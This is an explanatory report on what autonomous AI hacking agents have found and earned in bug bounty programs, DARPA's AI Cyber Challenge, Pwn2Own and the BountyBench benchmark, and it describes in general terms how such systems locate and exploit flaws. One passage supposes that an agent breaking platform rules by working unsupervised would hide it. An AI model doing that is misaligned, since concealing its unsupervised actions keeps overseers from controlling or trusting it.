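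A company can advertise a huge reward cheaply because it pays only if someone succeeds. When Apple raised its rewards, it offered $1 million for broad unauthorized access to iCloud and $100,000 for a complete bypass of Gatekeeper, the feature that checks downloaded programs on Macs. It said nobody had yet demonstrated a successful exploit in either category.

Price tables for whole industries can mislead in the same way. HackerOne's 2025 table puts the average critical bounty in cryptocurrency and blockchain at $488,467, but that industry's programs on HackerOne paid out only $953,505 that year for flaws of every severity, less than two such bounties. The table must therefore mostly reflect offers rather than payments, and HackerOne describes the corresponding figures in its 2026 report as "maximum bounties". The median offers for a critical flaw are more realistic, at $3,000 in computer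 software and $9,000 in internet services.

Top rewards also depend on conditions that most findings don't meet. OpenAI's base reward for a critical flaw in a main product such as ChatGPT is up to $30,000. Only an exceptional flaw can earn $100,000, and the rest of the $172,000 comes from bonuses, including larger ones for researchers at the higher levels of a loyalty program.

Programs can also change their rewards while a hunter is at work. In 2026 the Internet Bug Bounty, a sponsored fund on HackerOne, lowered its reward for a critical flaw from $9,250 to $2,257, according to CNews' *Работайте бесплатно. Крупнейшая в мире платформа для «белых» хакеров срезала выплаты* (2026). OpenAI raised its rewards that November and applied the increase to reports it had already received but not yet paid for.

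## What AI agents have found and been paid for

AI agents have earned some bounties, but the firms that run them publish far more about what the agents found than about how much they earned. XBOW, whose agent led HackerOne's US ranking in June 2025, released a detailed count of the agent's reports but no total for the bounties they earned.

Before turning to bounties, XBOW tested its agent on security puzzles in which the solver has to capture a hidden piece of data, and then on open-source software, where the agent could read the code. Customers liked the results, but outsiders asked how it would do against live websites whose code it couldn't see. XBOW could test this on HackerOne, where the companies themselves judged the results. By early 2025 Prins was quoting XBOW as saying it had reached eleventh place in the US with 65 reports, 20 of them critical.

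### How XBOW's agent worked

HackerOne's programs cover hundreds of thousands of possible targets, too many for a startup to search, so XBOW concentrated on certain kinds of flaw and ranked the sites by expected return. The ranking factors included login forms, the number of reachable pages, how the server answered requests, what technology it ran and whether a protective filter stood in front of it. XBOW compared page content and screenshots to find near-copies of the same site. Language models read the program rules with some human help, but this process went wrong at least once, and a program that forbids automatic scanners removed XBOW.

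Staff gave the agent a web address and sometimes a login. "Off it goes and it reports a bunch of exploits," de Moor told CyberScoop. A separate program, called a validator, then checked whether each attack really worked. Some validators used a language model, and others were ordinary code written for one kind of flaw. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a New York University professor who works on XBOW, credits the ordinary code. In NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*, he says he has given people good reasons "not to trust language models when they tell you there's a vulnerability".

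De Moor said between 0% and 10% of the agent's findings were false, depending on the kind of flaw. XBOW's security staff read every report before submitting it, to comply with HackerOne's policy on automated tools, and later withdrew some of the reports.

### What became of about 1,060 reports

XBOW submitted nearly 1,060 reports and listed what happened to 1,044 of them.

| Outcome by June 2025 | Reports | Share |
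|---|---|---|
| Confirmed and resolved | 130 | 12% |
| Confirmed, not resolved | 303 | 29% |
| New | 33 | 3% |
| Awaiting the program's review | 125 | 12% |
| Duplicate | 208 | 20% |
| Informative (no action needed) | 209 | 20% |
| Not applicable | 36 | 3% |

The 15 or so missing reports may be due to rounding or to a status that XBOW left out. Of the 886 reports that programs had decided on, 433 (49%) were confirmed, 23% were duplicates, and 28% were informative or not applicable. XBOW says many of the informative reports described flaws that a program's policy excluded, such as flaws in another company's software. XBOW's own staff closed most of the 36 not-applicable reports.

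XBOW gives severity figures only for the last 90 days of the run. Program owners rated 54 reports critical, 242 high, 524 medium (about 59%) and 65 low. These add up to 885, so XBOW filed most of its reports in those three months, at nearly ten a day, and someone on the security team had to check each one.

Other counts of XBOW's work differ from this one. The company also wrote that its agent had reported "thousands of validated vulnerabilities", which may include findings that staff never sent to HackerOne. It said program owners had confirmed every submission, but its own list of outcomes contradicts this. NYU gives a total of 285 vulnerabilities without explaining it, which could be from an earlier date or a single quarter. The list of outcomes is the best guide because it accounts for nearly every report.

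### What first place measured

XBOW ranked first in the US by reputation, not earnings. Prins told CyberScoop that XBOW resembled hunters who find many small bugs rather than a few critical ones. He put its score at around 17, apparently on HackerOne's 1-to-50 scale for a bug's severity and reach.

XBOW says that most of its 303 confirmed but unresolved reports went to vulnerability disclosure programs, which don't pay, so at least 152 of its 433 confirmed reports earned nothing. Hunters who want money have little reason to search these programs, so an agent faces less competition there. If the other 281 reports had each earned HackerOne's average bounty of $1,090, XBOW would have received about $306,000. That figure is probably too high, because some of the resolved reports may also have gone to unpaid programs.

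The real sum was probably much lower. A security researcher who was building a competing product looked up XBOW's public HackerOne profile in 2026 and put its bounties at less than $40,000 since February 2024. XBOW hasn't confirmed this figure, and a public profile might leave out some payments. If the figure is right, XBOW earned less than $40 for each report it filed. De Moor told CyberScoop in 2025 that bounties had brought in less than the agent cost to run, which seems to be the company's last public statement about bounty income.

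HackerOne separated companies from individual hunters in its rankings after complaints about comparing them. Firms that announce a high rank in 2026 have therefore usually beaten other firms, not the best individual hunters.

### FireCompass's places on the 2026 boards

FireCompass (2026) claims three high places for its agent on HackerOne's leaderboards, recorded on July 17, 2026. FireCompass filtered the boards to show only US businesses testing web applications. The agent was third on the US country board for the previous quarter. In the quarter then under way, it was second for reputation from critical flaws, ahead of XBOW, and first among "Up and Comers". HackerOne restarts these boards every quarter, so the two later places reflect about two and a half weeks of competition.

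FireCompass filed 150 reports from April to June. Programs accepted 19 of them, closed 58 as duplicates and 49 as informative, and judged 6 not applicable. The other 18 were still open. The 19 accepted reports were enough for third place on a filtered leaderboard. XBOW had 433 when it led the whole US ranking the year before, though it had built up that total over a longer period.

FireCompass stresses that its agent was precise, because programs judged only 4% of its reports not applicable. But a report marked informative earns no more than one marked not applicable, and together the two made up 42% of the reports that programs had decided on. Another 44% were duplicates, compared with 23% for XBOW. FireCompass blames the duplicates on its slow human review. Its agent may also have faced more competition than XBOW did, since XBOW filed many of its reports with programs that pay nothing.

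FireCompass doesn't say what it earned. At HackerOne's average of about $966 per valid report, 19 reports would bring in around $18,000. The total could be higher, because nearly two-thirds of the agent's severity-rated reports were high or critical, or lower, if some accepted reports went to programs that don't pay. Everything known about this run comes from the company and its backers. EIN Presswire's *EC-Council Investee Company FireCompass' AI Pentest Agent Reaches HackerOne's Top 3* (2026) is a press release in which the president of EC-Council, an investor in FireCompass, says the result validates his organization's strategy. Shinobi, which topped the business board that August, has also published its rank but not its earnings.

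### Agents whose earnings somebody has stated

The earliest sum comes from academic research. *PropertyGPT* (2024) describes a tool that looks for flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and often hold money. The tool gives OpenAI's language model GPT-4 examples of rules that experts wrote for other contracts and asks for similar rules for a new one. A rule might require that a withdrawal reduce the balance by the amount withdrawn. If a rule doesn't compile, the tool returns the error to the model for another try. These retries raised the share of usable rules from 63% to 87%. A separate prover then checks whether the contract can break each rule.

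The researchers ran PropertyGPT on four projects from the platforms Secure3 and Code4rena. It produced 22 findings, or 24 according to another passage of the paper, and the projects confirmed and fixed 12. One of these flaws let a single participant withdraw more than their share of fees, because the contract checked only that withdrawals did not exceed the total pool. The researchers received $8,256, an average of $688 per confirmed flaw. PropertyGPT is less of an agent than XBOW because it follows a fixed sequence of steps, and the researchers chose the projects.

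Thacker (2026) gives a fuller account in *we built a hackbot*, which describes the agent that he and a fellow bounty hunter called JD ran in the first half of 2026. JD works full time as a cardiologist. Their first version produced many worthless reports. It spent about twenty minutes on a target, accepted the first plausible explanation for what it saw and stopped. They then made it work in a loop, judging each result and setting itself new tasks. This version searched more thoroughly but wasted hours on sites with little to find, so they added a second agent to decide when a target deserved more time.

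Thacker and JD also built an agent only to disprove the other agents' findings. It cut the share of false findings from about 80% to about 60%. Programs later dismissed only 14 of the 126 reports the pair counts, or 11%. If 60% of findings were still false when they reached the two hunters, the 112 real ones would have arrived with about 168 false ones, most of which the hunters must have thrown out before filing. The agent may have become more accurate later in the run, which would lower this estimate. Either way, Thacker's description of a system that "two guys point at a target and walk away from" seems to leave out a good deal of checking.

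Thacker says that 112 of the 126 findings, or 89%, were "confirmed real". That total combines 35 duplicates with 77 reports that programs had accepted or were still reviewing, so programs could still reject some of the 77. The findings were much more severe than those in XBOW's run, with 49 rated critical and 39 high.

The largest bounty was $15,000, for a flaw that let an attacker take over someone's account with one click. Thacker gives amounts for eleven others, from $240 to $7,500, which bring the total to $53,326. The full total may be higher, because many serious findings were still waiting for a decision. Split evenly between two people, $53,326 is about $26,700 each for half a year, before costs, compared with HackerOne's median of $13,800 for a full year.

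This is the best public evidence that an agent can earn its operators more than a typical hunter makes. We can't tell from it how much the agent added, because both men already had good records and might have earned a fair part of the money without it. Some of the income also depended on their standing, since the $7,500 bounty included a 50% bonus from one of Google's invitation-only live hacking events.

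Thacker also reports a single overnight run by FUZZ-E, an agent built by the company Autonomous Cyber, against targets he had picked. It found three flaws. One earned $5,000, another earned $4,580, and the third was a duplicate. Thacker published this result because it impressed him, and nobody has said how many other nights earned nothing, so the $9,580 total doesn't show what the agent regularly earns.

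The largest claim comes from the startup Grego AI, which says it received $250,000 for a flaw that could have let an attacker drain $27.7 million from a blockchain system (SiliconANGLE, *AI security startup Grego AI debuts, claims record $250,000 bounty*, May 12, 2026). The company's agents each follow a different route through the code and try out an attack in an isolated copy, and the system discards any attack it can't reproduce. Grego AI says an AI system discovered the flaw entirely on its own, but it hasn't named the blockchain system, so outsiders can't confirm the payment with the payer. Its chief executive, Justus Hanna, is a top-30 bounty hunter, and the company doesn't explain what he or his colleagues did to help find the flaw.

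The remaining case has little documentation. Blockchain News (2026) summarizes a March 25, 2026 post in which a security researcher called Nagli said that Red Agent, a tool from the security company Wiz, earned $10,000 for critical flaws in Apple's AI agents "without any human intervention".

| Agent | Sum stated | Who states it | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| PropertyGPT | $8,256 | The researchers | Chose the projects and received the money |
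| FUZZ-E | $9,580 for one night | Thacker | Chose the targets |
| Wiz Red Agent | $10,000 | A researcher's post | Nothing, according to the post |
| XBOW | Under $40,000 in about two years | A competitor reading its public profile | Ranked targets, supplied logins, reviewed every report |
| Thacker and JD's agent | At least $53,326 in half a year | The two hunters | Chose targets and apparently discarded many false findings |
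| Hacktron | $170,000 | The company | A team of hackers worked with its agents |
| Grego AI | $250,000 | The company | Not stated |

Most of these sums are self-reported, and successful operators have more reason to publish than unsuccessful ones. The two largest are single payments. Grego AI's one bounty is nearly five times what Thacker and JD list for half a year of searching. Among human hunters, too, a few large rewards make up much of the money.

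### Which flaws agents find

In 2025, agents did best with flaws that a program could check. XBOW's list included planted scripts, commands slipped into databases and exposed passwords or keys. In The Star's *One of the best hackers in the US is an AI bot* (2025), de Moor said that XBOW's agent did badly with flaws in a product's design. On a medical website, somebody had to tell it that prescriptions are private, and it wouldn't recognize that a doctor may see many patients' prescriptions while a patient may see only their own.

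By 2026, flaws of this kind had become some of the agents' most common findings. FireCompass's largest groups in its main quarter were information disclosure (25 reports), misconfiguration (19), improper access control (18), swapped identifiers (17) and faulty login checks (16). Flaws that make a website reflect a script back to a visitor are easy to test for, but accounted for only 6 reports. Many of the flaws that Thacker lists also let a user read or change somebody else's records. He says letting the agent work from logged-in accounts improved the quality of the findings more than anything else, because hunters can rarely reach such flaws any other way. These flaws also tend to earn larger bounties than those that let an attacker plant scripts.

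It is harder to judge how well agents find business logic flaws. These flaws made up 5 of the 150 reports from FireCompass's agent, or about 3%, compared with about 2% of all valid reports on HackerOne in the year to June 2025, when most hunters were human. However, the agent's reports may have been less likely to prove valid, and FireCompass doesn't break down outcomes by type of flaw.

HackerOne's Sprague told Zorz in November 2026 that AI is still less reliable when a weakness depends on how a business operates, such as an approval that someone can bypass, or when several harmless-looking behaviors together let an attacker take over an account. In an earlier newsletter, Thacker guessed that agents could find perhaps 1% of the flaws in a well-defended live application, mostly simple ones that took a single step. His most elaborate finding of 2026 is some evidence against Sprague's second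 point. It joined about a dozen steps in a portal that Google runs for its business partners. He credits the last step, which gave an ordinary administrator power over every organization, to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. People carried out several of the earlier steps, so Sprague may still be right about agents working alone.

When agents can read a program's code, they often miss flaws because they never look in the right place. PentesterLab (2026), a company that teaches security testing, describes Eddie Zhang's experiment with a flaw in phpIPAM, a tool for managing network addresses. The flaw was unpublished, so models could not have learned about it in training. A conventional code scanner missed it, and so did Strix, an open-source hacking agent, after almost 12 hours and 60 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process). The strongest commercial models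 found it only some of the time.

A model running on Zhang's own equipment found the flaw every time, because a simple program made it read the code one file at a time. Almost every model recognized the flaw when it reached the right file. The same program later found a previously unknown flaw in myVesta, another piece of open-source software, within eight hours. Reading all the code took 120 million tokens, twice what Strix used, so an agent's results depend partly on how much reading its operator will pay for.

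*No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) also finds that agents searching operating systems, device software and web applications do best when they follow a structured series of steps rather than a single request to find vulnerabilities. XBOW's validators and Thacker's supervising agent are versions of the same idea. An operator's income may therefore depend as much on the software around the model as on the model itself, which helps explain why firms that can all rent similar models get different results.

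Wider evidence suggests that agents now find more than shallow flaws. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of published evidence and a decade of vulnerability records, finds that the number of disclosed vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026 and that a growing share were rated high or critical in severity. Reports of severe flaws at least ten years old in widely used code also became several times as frequent. The review links these changes to better language models, though people were also searching harder with every kind of tool. The records include unpaid disclosures, and total disclosures rose much faster than HackerOne's payouts, which grew 26% in the first half of the year.

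### No documented case of an agent paid without a human

An agent that supported itself through bounties would have to find and prove a flaw, submit the report and collect the money. There is good evidence that agents can do the first step. Lbath and colleagues conclude that agents had found, validated and patched flaws in real software without human help before the most capable models of 2026 appeared. They add that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have since reached similar autonomy in finding and validating flaws. An unsupervised agent would not need a leading company's model for that part of the work.

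There seems to be no public record of an agent finding a flaw, reporting it and receiving the bounty on its own. The Wiz case comes closest, but "without any human intervention" describes only how the agent identified the flaws. It doesn't establish who filed the report with Apple or received the $10,000. In the other cases where operators describe their work, people at least chose the targets, and the money went to a person or a company.

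This absence is weaker evidence about agents' ability than it looks. HackerOne requires a human to confirm every finding and pays the operator, so no agent whose operator follows the rules can appear there as working alone. An agent that broke the rules would have reason to hide it, and readers can't tell from a well-written report whether a person checked it.

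## Prize competitions for automated hacking

The largest known payments for hacking without human help came from a government contest. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, a government agency that funds health research. Teams had to build systems that find and repair vulnerabilities in open-source software. Trail of Bits (2025), a security company that entered, says the contest was open to the public and the organizers prohibited human interaction.

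Forty-two teams entered DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge. A semifinal in August 2024 reduced the field to seven, and DARPA (2024) announced $2 million for each of them. According to DARPA (2025), the seven then competed for another $8.5 million in the final.

### The task and the scoring

Zhang, Park, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account of the final in *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*. About half of them were on the winning team, and most of the rest came from rival teams and the organizers. This let them use the contest's own database, but also gave them some reason to present the contest well.

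The organizers built 48 scored tasks from 24 open-source projects, including curl and the network analyzer Wireshark. In 16 tasks, a system searched a project's entire code, as a developer might before a release. In the other 32, it examined a recent change to the code.

The tasks contained 63 known flaws. The organizers wrote most of these by hand, modeling them on old flaws, so that a language model couldn't recall the answers from its training data. A few were real flaws that turned up while the organizers were preparing the tasks. Because the projects were real software, a system could also find flaws that nobody knew about, and eight of the tasks had no known flaws.

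A system earned 1 to 2 points for an input that triggered a flaw, such as by crashing the program, and 3 to 6 for a patch that removed the flaw without breaking anything. It earned up to 1 point for judging whether another tool's alarm was real. Correctly grouping all the findings about one flaw earned up to 7 points, and a wrong grouping could lose as many. The organizers based these values on how much of a developer's time each result would save or waste. Triggering inputs and patches lost value as time passed, down to half for those sent at the last minute.

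*ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's paper about its system, gives the score for each task as:

task score = accuracy multiplier × (proofs + patches + alarm checks + groupings)

The multiplier lowers a score only slightly unless most submissions are wrong. A system that is right 90% of the time loses almost nothing, one that is right half the time loses 6%, and one that is right 40% of the time loses 13%. These figures fit the formula 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r is the share of submissions that are correct. Even a small penalty can cost a team prize money. Before the penalty, the security company Theori had about 227 points and Trail of Bits had 220. Theori lost 16 points and finished third, which paid $1.5 million less than second place.

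Unlike an ordinary bounty program, the competition also let several teams earn points for the same flaw. Zhang and colleagues' figures imply about 203 correct proofs, not counting repeats by the same team. The teams together found at most 79 different flaws, so at least 124 of those proofs would have been duplicates in a bounty program.

### What the finalists found

The final ran for about 143 hours. The seven systems together found 54 of the 63 known flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The semifinal rates were 37% and 25%. Early reports, such as CyberScoop's, give 77% and 61% for the final because DARPA first counted 70 flaws and later corrected the number. The average time to submit a patch was 45 minutes.

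DARPA also counted 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and the teams patched 11 of them. All 11 were in Java software, and the teams patched none of the six flaws in C software. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 such flaws in 10 projects, with 12 patched. Every team found at least one such flaw.

| Team | Final score | Cost of running its system in the final | Prizes, semifinal and final |
|---|---|---|---|
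| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | $103,300 | $6 million |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | $39,600 | $5 million |
| Theori | 210.7 | $31,800 | $3.5 million |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | $75,400 | $2 million |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | $57,800 | $2 million |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | $39,800 | $2 million |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | $7,800 | $2 million |

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per competition task and compared this with bounties of hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. The comparison is misleading because one flaw can produce several successes. In *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, DARPA's program manager, Carney, presents $152 as the cost per success, where each proof, patch, alarm check or grouping counts as one. A system that found and fixed a single flaw could record three.

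The number of successes also looks too high. Running all seven systems cost $359,000, including $82,000 for language models, so a cost of $152 per success implies about 2,400 successes. Zhang and colleagues' figures, which exclude duplicates, imply only about 430 correct submissions, at roughly $830 each. DARPA may have counted duplicates, since Lacrosse's system alone sent more than 1,200 proofs of one flaw.

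Correct proofs of vulnerability are the closest match to a bounty report. Dividing each team's total running cost by its number of correct proofs gives about $900 per proof for Theori and $2,400 for Team Atlanta, though those totals also paid for patches. The organizers had chosen projects already set up for automated testing, and most tasks contained a flaw, whereas a bounty hunter also has to pay for searches of code that may have none.

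### How the winning system worked

Team Atlanta had members from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and the South Korean universities KAIST and POSTECH. Its system, Atlantis, combined language models with fuzzing, a conventional technique that feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs and records which ones make it crash. Fuzzing software keeps the inputs that reach new parts of the code and alters them further. It works poorly when a program accepts only a precise format, because random changes rarely produce a valid input.

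Atlantis used language models to get past these obstacles. A model read the code that receives the input and wrote correctly formatted inputs, or short programs to generate them, as starting points for the fuzzing software. When the fuzzing got stuck, a model examined the code blocking it and wrote inputs to get through. Atlantis also analyzed the conditions in a program to calculate which input would make it follow a particular path.

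Other agents looked for flaws by reading the code. They considered possible flaws flagged by a model along with the results of a conventional code scanner, and picked the most likely candidates. The system first looked for an input that reached the suspect code, then for one that triggered the flaw. Agents could watch the program run in a debugger, a tool that pauses a program and shows its internal state. Atlantis passed even their failed attempts to the fuzzing software, since an input that almost works may need only a small random change.

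Atlantis ran eight patching agents with different designs and stopped when one produced a patch that passed its checks. To check a patch, it rebuilt the program, tried the crashing input again and ran the project's own tests. Before submitting the patch, it also tried the other crashing inputs it had collected.

To see how much the language models added, Zhang and colleagues ran fuzzing without them. It found 34 of the 63 known flaws, 30 of 40 in C and 4 of 23 in Java. Together, six of the seven finalists found 22 flaws that fuzzing had missed. Fifteen of these were in tasks that focused on a recent code change, where a model could read the altered lines and work out what might go wrong.

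Models were less dependable at repairs. Zhang and colleagues gave the crashing inputs to two simpler patching agents, and human reviewers found that 38% to 46% of the patches that passed every automated test were still wrong. Some of the wrong patches hid the crash without removing its cause. The better finalists had error rates of 16% to 21%.

Atlantis won mainly because it kept running. Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive early on, but their systems largely stopped scoring partway through the final, likely because of a Wireshark task that needed about a terabyte of disk space. Lacrosse's system ran out of memory on the machine that assigned its work, and 42-b3yond-6ug lost most of its points for patches because of a submission bug. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a reliable system using only standard techniques would have finished in the top three.

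### What the prizes were worth

The two rounds paid $22.5 million in total, an average of about $536,000 for each of the 42 entrants, but the 35 teams eliminated in the semifinal won nothing. Four of the seven finalists won nothing more in the final, so Lacrosse earned the same $2 million as the fourth-placed team despite scoring almost no points.

The finalists' running costs were small compared with their prizes. Each team had a budget of $85,000 for computing and $50,000 in language model credits donated by AI companies. The main expense was probably the people who spent up to two years building the systems, but Zhang and colleagues don't report wages. If an engineer costs $200,000 a year, a $2 million prize covers five engineers for two years, while the average of $536,000 per entrant covers little more than one.

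Some teams spent much less on development. All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain was one of the smallest finalists and used AI tools to write more than 90% of its code, yet it came fourth. Cheaper development would raise the profit from a fixed prize but also let more teams compete for it.

DARPA and ARPA-H offered the finalists another $1.4 million to apply their technology to important real-world software. The finalists also agreed to release their systems as open source, so rivals and bounty hunters can copy them.

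### Pwn2Own and other contests in 2026

DARPA didn't announce a successor to AIxCC when it released the results. Its previous contest for autonomous hacking systems, the Cyber Grand Challenge, ended in 2016, so operators can't rely on such prizes for regular income.

The software company Trend Micro runs Pwn2Own several times a year through its Zero Day Initiative. Contestants attack fully updated phones, printers, browsers and other products, and the organizers report the flaws to the makers. The totals for 2026 come from *Pwn2Own Automotive 2026* (Childs, 2026), *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 Day Three Results and Master of Pwn* (Zero Day Initiative, 2026) and *Hacker knacken Handys und kassieren 1,2 Millionen* (Heute).

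| Contest in 2026 | Total paid | Previously unknown flaws | Average per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automotive, January | $1,047,000 | 76 | $13,800 |
| Berlin, May | $1,298,250 | 47 | $27,600 |
| Ireland, October | $1,262,000 | 98 | $12,900 |
| All three | $3,607,250 | 221 | $16,300 |

The average prize is far above an ordinary bounty, but the prizes total less than 2% of the roughly $200 million a year that bounty programs probably pay. A few teams win much of the prize money. In Berlin, the top team won $505,000, and the top three together won 65% of the money.

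The Zero Day Initiative's eligibility and entry rules for the October contest don't restrict the use of AI to find flaws. They limit each company to one registration and require contestants to be adults, demonstrate their attacks in person and prove their identity if asked. An operator could therefore enter a flaw that an agent had found, but an unsupervised agent could not take part.

At Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, Trend Micro found that only a few teams worked entirely without AI agents. A company researcher who took part in some of the private briefings after the attacks reports in *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026) that everyone he asked had used a language model in some way. Many had used coding agents to look for flaws and reported a lot of false alarms. Some used AI mainly to develop the attack or write the required paper. Pwn2Own prizes therefore can't show how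 much an agent would earn alone.

Trend Micro received a record number of submissions for its Berlin contest and closed registration early, which it links to the spread of AI agents. The Berlin rules set no minimum earnings, but contestants in the October contest must already have earned $15,000 from the Zero Day Initiative, with up to ten exceptions. Trend Micro also limited each contestant to five entries and closed registration after 80. It probably added the earnings requirement because of the crowding, which makes it harder for new operators to enter.

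A contestant who breaks into a target may still earn much less than the advertised prize. If several people register for the same target, the organizers draw the order at random, and the first to succeed wins the full amount. They may pay less for an attack that uses a known flaw. In Ireland, the listed prize for a remote attack on Samsung's Galaxy S26 phone was $50,000, but the three teams that broke into it on the first day each used at least one flaw Samsung already knew about and received $31,250, $15,750 and $11,000, as Origo's *Rájárt a rúd a Samsung Galaxy S26-ra* (2026) reports.

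Three attacks on Google's Pixel 10 earned $300,000, $150,000 and $112,500, according to KultureGeek's *Pwn2Own : le Pixel 10 et le Galaxy S26 compromis*. Together they made up 45% of the prize money paid in Ireland. Dotekomanie's *Hackeři prolomili Pixel 10 a odnesli si přes 560 tisíc dolarů* (2026) reports 51 successes out of 63, which are presumably attempts because the rules list only about 20 products. The other 48 successes earned an average of about $14,600. Contestants have to pay for weeks of preparation out of their winnings, and a product update shortly before the contest can make the work useless.

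Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Ireland 2025* (2025) lists $1,024,750 in prizes for 73 flaws. The next year, the number of flaws rose 34% and the prize money rose 23%, so the average per flaw fell from about $14,000 to $12,900. The organizers also changed the list of targets, so more capable tools may not explain these changes.

A few smaller contests judge the AI system itself. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (2026) describes one at the student event CSAW, in which language models solve security puzzles. A solution counts only if the team provides full records of how the system reached it. In 2024, solved puzzles made up half the score, and judges awarded the rest for creativity and presentation.

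In a 2025 contest called "AI vs Human", AI teams competed against people. *CAI* (2025), a paper about one of the AI entrants, shows that most AI teams finished with close to 15,900 points. The system it describes solved its last puzzle 30 minutes before the next AI team. When many systems can solve the same puzzles, a prize for first place goes to the one that finishes slightly sooner.

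## Whether bounties cover the cost of the search

The finalists in DARPA's contest received donated model credits, but a bounty hunter has to recover the cost of every search from the few that succeed. For one search, an operator can expect on average:

net income = (chance of a valid report × chance of being first × reward) − computing − checking

A search is one run of the agent against one target. The chance of a valid report is the share of searches that produce one. The chance of being first is the share of valid reports that aren't duplicates. The reward is the average bounty for a valid report that isn't a duplicate. Computing is the cost of language model fees and rented machines. Checking is the cost of paying people to review the agent's claims, including the false ones.

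The table uses round numbers for illustration. It assumes that one search in ten leads to a valid report, the average reward is $1,000, and each search costs $30 in computing and $20 in checking. Only the chance of being first to report a bug varies. Two of the values for that chance come from real results. In 2025, 433 of XBOW's 641 valid reports were first, and in the spring of 2026, 19 of FireCompass's 77 were.

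| Chance of being first | Expected reward per search | Cost per search | Net income per search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $100 | $50 | +$50 |
| 68% (XBOW) | $68 | $50 | +$18 |
| 50% | $50 | $50 | $0 |
| 25% (FireCompass) | $25 | $50 | −$25 |

The agent finds the same number of real flaws in every row. It goes from a profit to a loss only because rivals file sooner, and the operator has already paid for the search and the check by the time it learns a report is a duplicate. XBOW's 68% is probably too favorable an estimate for paid programs, because many of its reports went to unpaid ones. Even in the profitable rows, at least nine searches in ten lose money, so an operator needs enough savings to cover long runs of losses.

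Improving one term can also worsen another. Easy targets raise the chance of a valid report but lower the chance of being first. Hiring more reviewers gets reports in sooner but makes each search cost more.

### BountyBench, a test priced in real bounties

In *BountyBench* (May 2025), Zhang, Ji and colleagues at Stanford tried to measure both the cost of finding flaws and the bounties paid for them. They used 40 flaws that had already earned bounties, from 25 open-source projects including curl and the web framework Django. Rewards for reporting the flaws ranged from $40 to $30,485, and rewards for fixing them averaged about a quarter as much.

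Each flaw gave rise to three tasks:

- **Detect.** The agent gets the project's code, a running copy and test accounts, but no hint about what is wrong. It has to produce an attack that works on the current version and fails on a version with one of the known flaws repaired. An attack that breaks something basic, such as by making the server unavailable, also counts.
- **Exploit.** The agent gets a description of one flaw and has to carry out a specified attack on it.
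- **Patch.** The agent gets the description and has to repair the code so that the attack fails and the project's own tests still pass.

One of the flaws let a user delete another organization's project. A successful patch added one condition to the line of code that deletes projects.

The researchers tested eight agents and gave each up to three attempts per task. Three were commercial programming agents (Anthropic's Claude Code, and OpenAI's Codex with each of two models). The other five each ran a different model in a simple loop written by the researchers. The costs in the table are model fees for all 40 tasks, including failures.

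| Agent | Detect: success | Detect: cost | Detect: rewards minus cost | Exploit: success | Patch: success | Patch: cost | Patch: rewards minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 5% | $185 | +$1,165 | 57.5% | 87.5% | $82 | +$13,780 |
| Codex, o3 | 12.5% | $123 | +$3,597 | 47.5% | 90% | $45 | +$14,107 |
| Codex, o4-mini | 5% | $70 | +$2,330 | 32.5% | 90% | $21 | +$14,401 |
| Simple loop, o3 | 0% | $368 | −$368 | 37.5% | 35% | $298 | +$2,918 |
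| Simple loop, GPT-4.1 | 0% | $44 | −$44 | 55% | 50% | $29 | +$4,391 |
| Simple loop, Gemini 2.5 | 2.5% | $66 | +$1,014 | 40% | 45% | $37 | +$3,795 |
| Simple loop, Claude 3.7 | 5% | $203 | +$822 | 67.5% | 60% | $66 | +$11,218 |
| Simple loop, DeepSeek-R1 | 2.5% | $115 | +$10 | 37.5% | 50% | $46 | +$4,273 |

The eight agents together won $9,700 for finding flaws and $69,508 for patching them. These totals count a flaw once for each agent that succeeded on it. If each bounty pays out only once, they fall to $5,825 and about $14,800. An earlier summary by Zhang and colleagues covered only five agents, so its totals are $5,855 and $47,821.

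Patching paid better than finding flaws because the agent already knew what was wrong. To find a flaw, it had to search projects that often ran to hundreds of thousands of lines, and the best agent succeeded 5 times in 40. The same agent repaired 36 of the 40. Each repair earned less than the matching report, but the agent succeeded about seven times as often, so patching earned more in total. One patch reward of $7,621 also probably accounts for over half of what the best agents won.

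Hunters can't collect much of the patching money, though, because somebody has to find the flaw first and the owner often does the repair. For the three bounties that came through the Internet Bug Bounty, a fifth of the award is set aside for repairs and goes to the software project. The Detect columns are therefore the better guide to bounty income.

Those columns show a profit for six of the eight agents, but under favorable conditions. Every project contained at least one flaw that somebody had paid for, and no rival could report it first. The researchers also checked each attack automatically against a repaired copy of the software, which a real bounty hunter doesn't have. Codex with o3 made at most 120 attempts to find flaws, and paying a person about $30 to check each result would have erased its $3,597 surplus. About $1,800 of the $9,700 was for flaws made public before the models'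 training data ended, so the models may have read about them.

The researchers also told the agents what category of weakness to look for. With this hint, Codex with o3 found $6,630 worth of flaws for about $98. The standard list has fewer than 1,000 categories, so Zhang and colleagues suggest that an operator could try each one. But each hinted task cost about $2.44 and yielded about $166 on average, so the operator would lose money after trying roughly 68 categories per target, unless the extra searches turned up other flaws.

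### Newer models are better, and still find less than they fix

*BountyBench* tested models from the first half of 2025, so its scores are out of date. There seem to be no published scores for the leading models of 2026. Stanford AIMS Lab's results page for the benchmark covers ten agents, two more than the paper.

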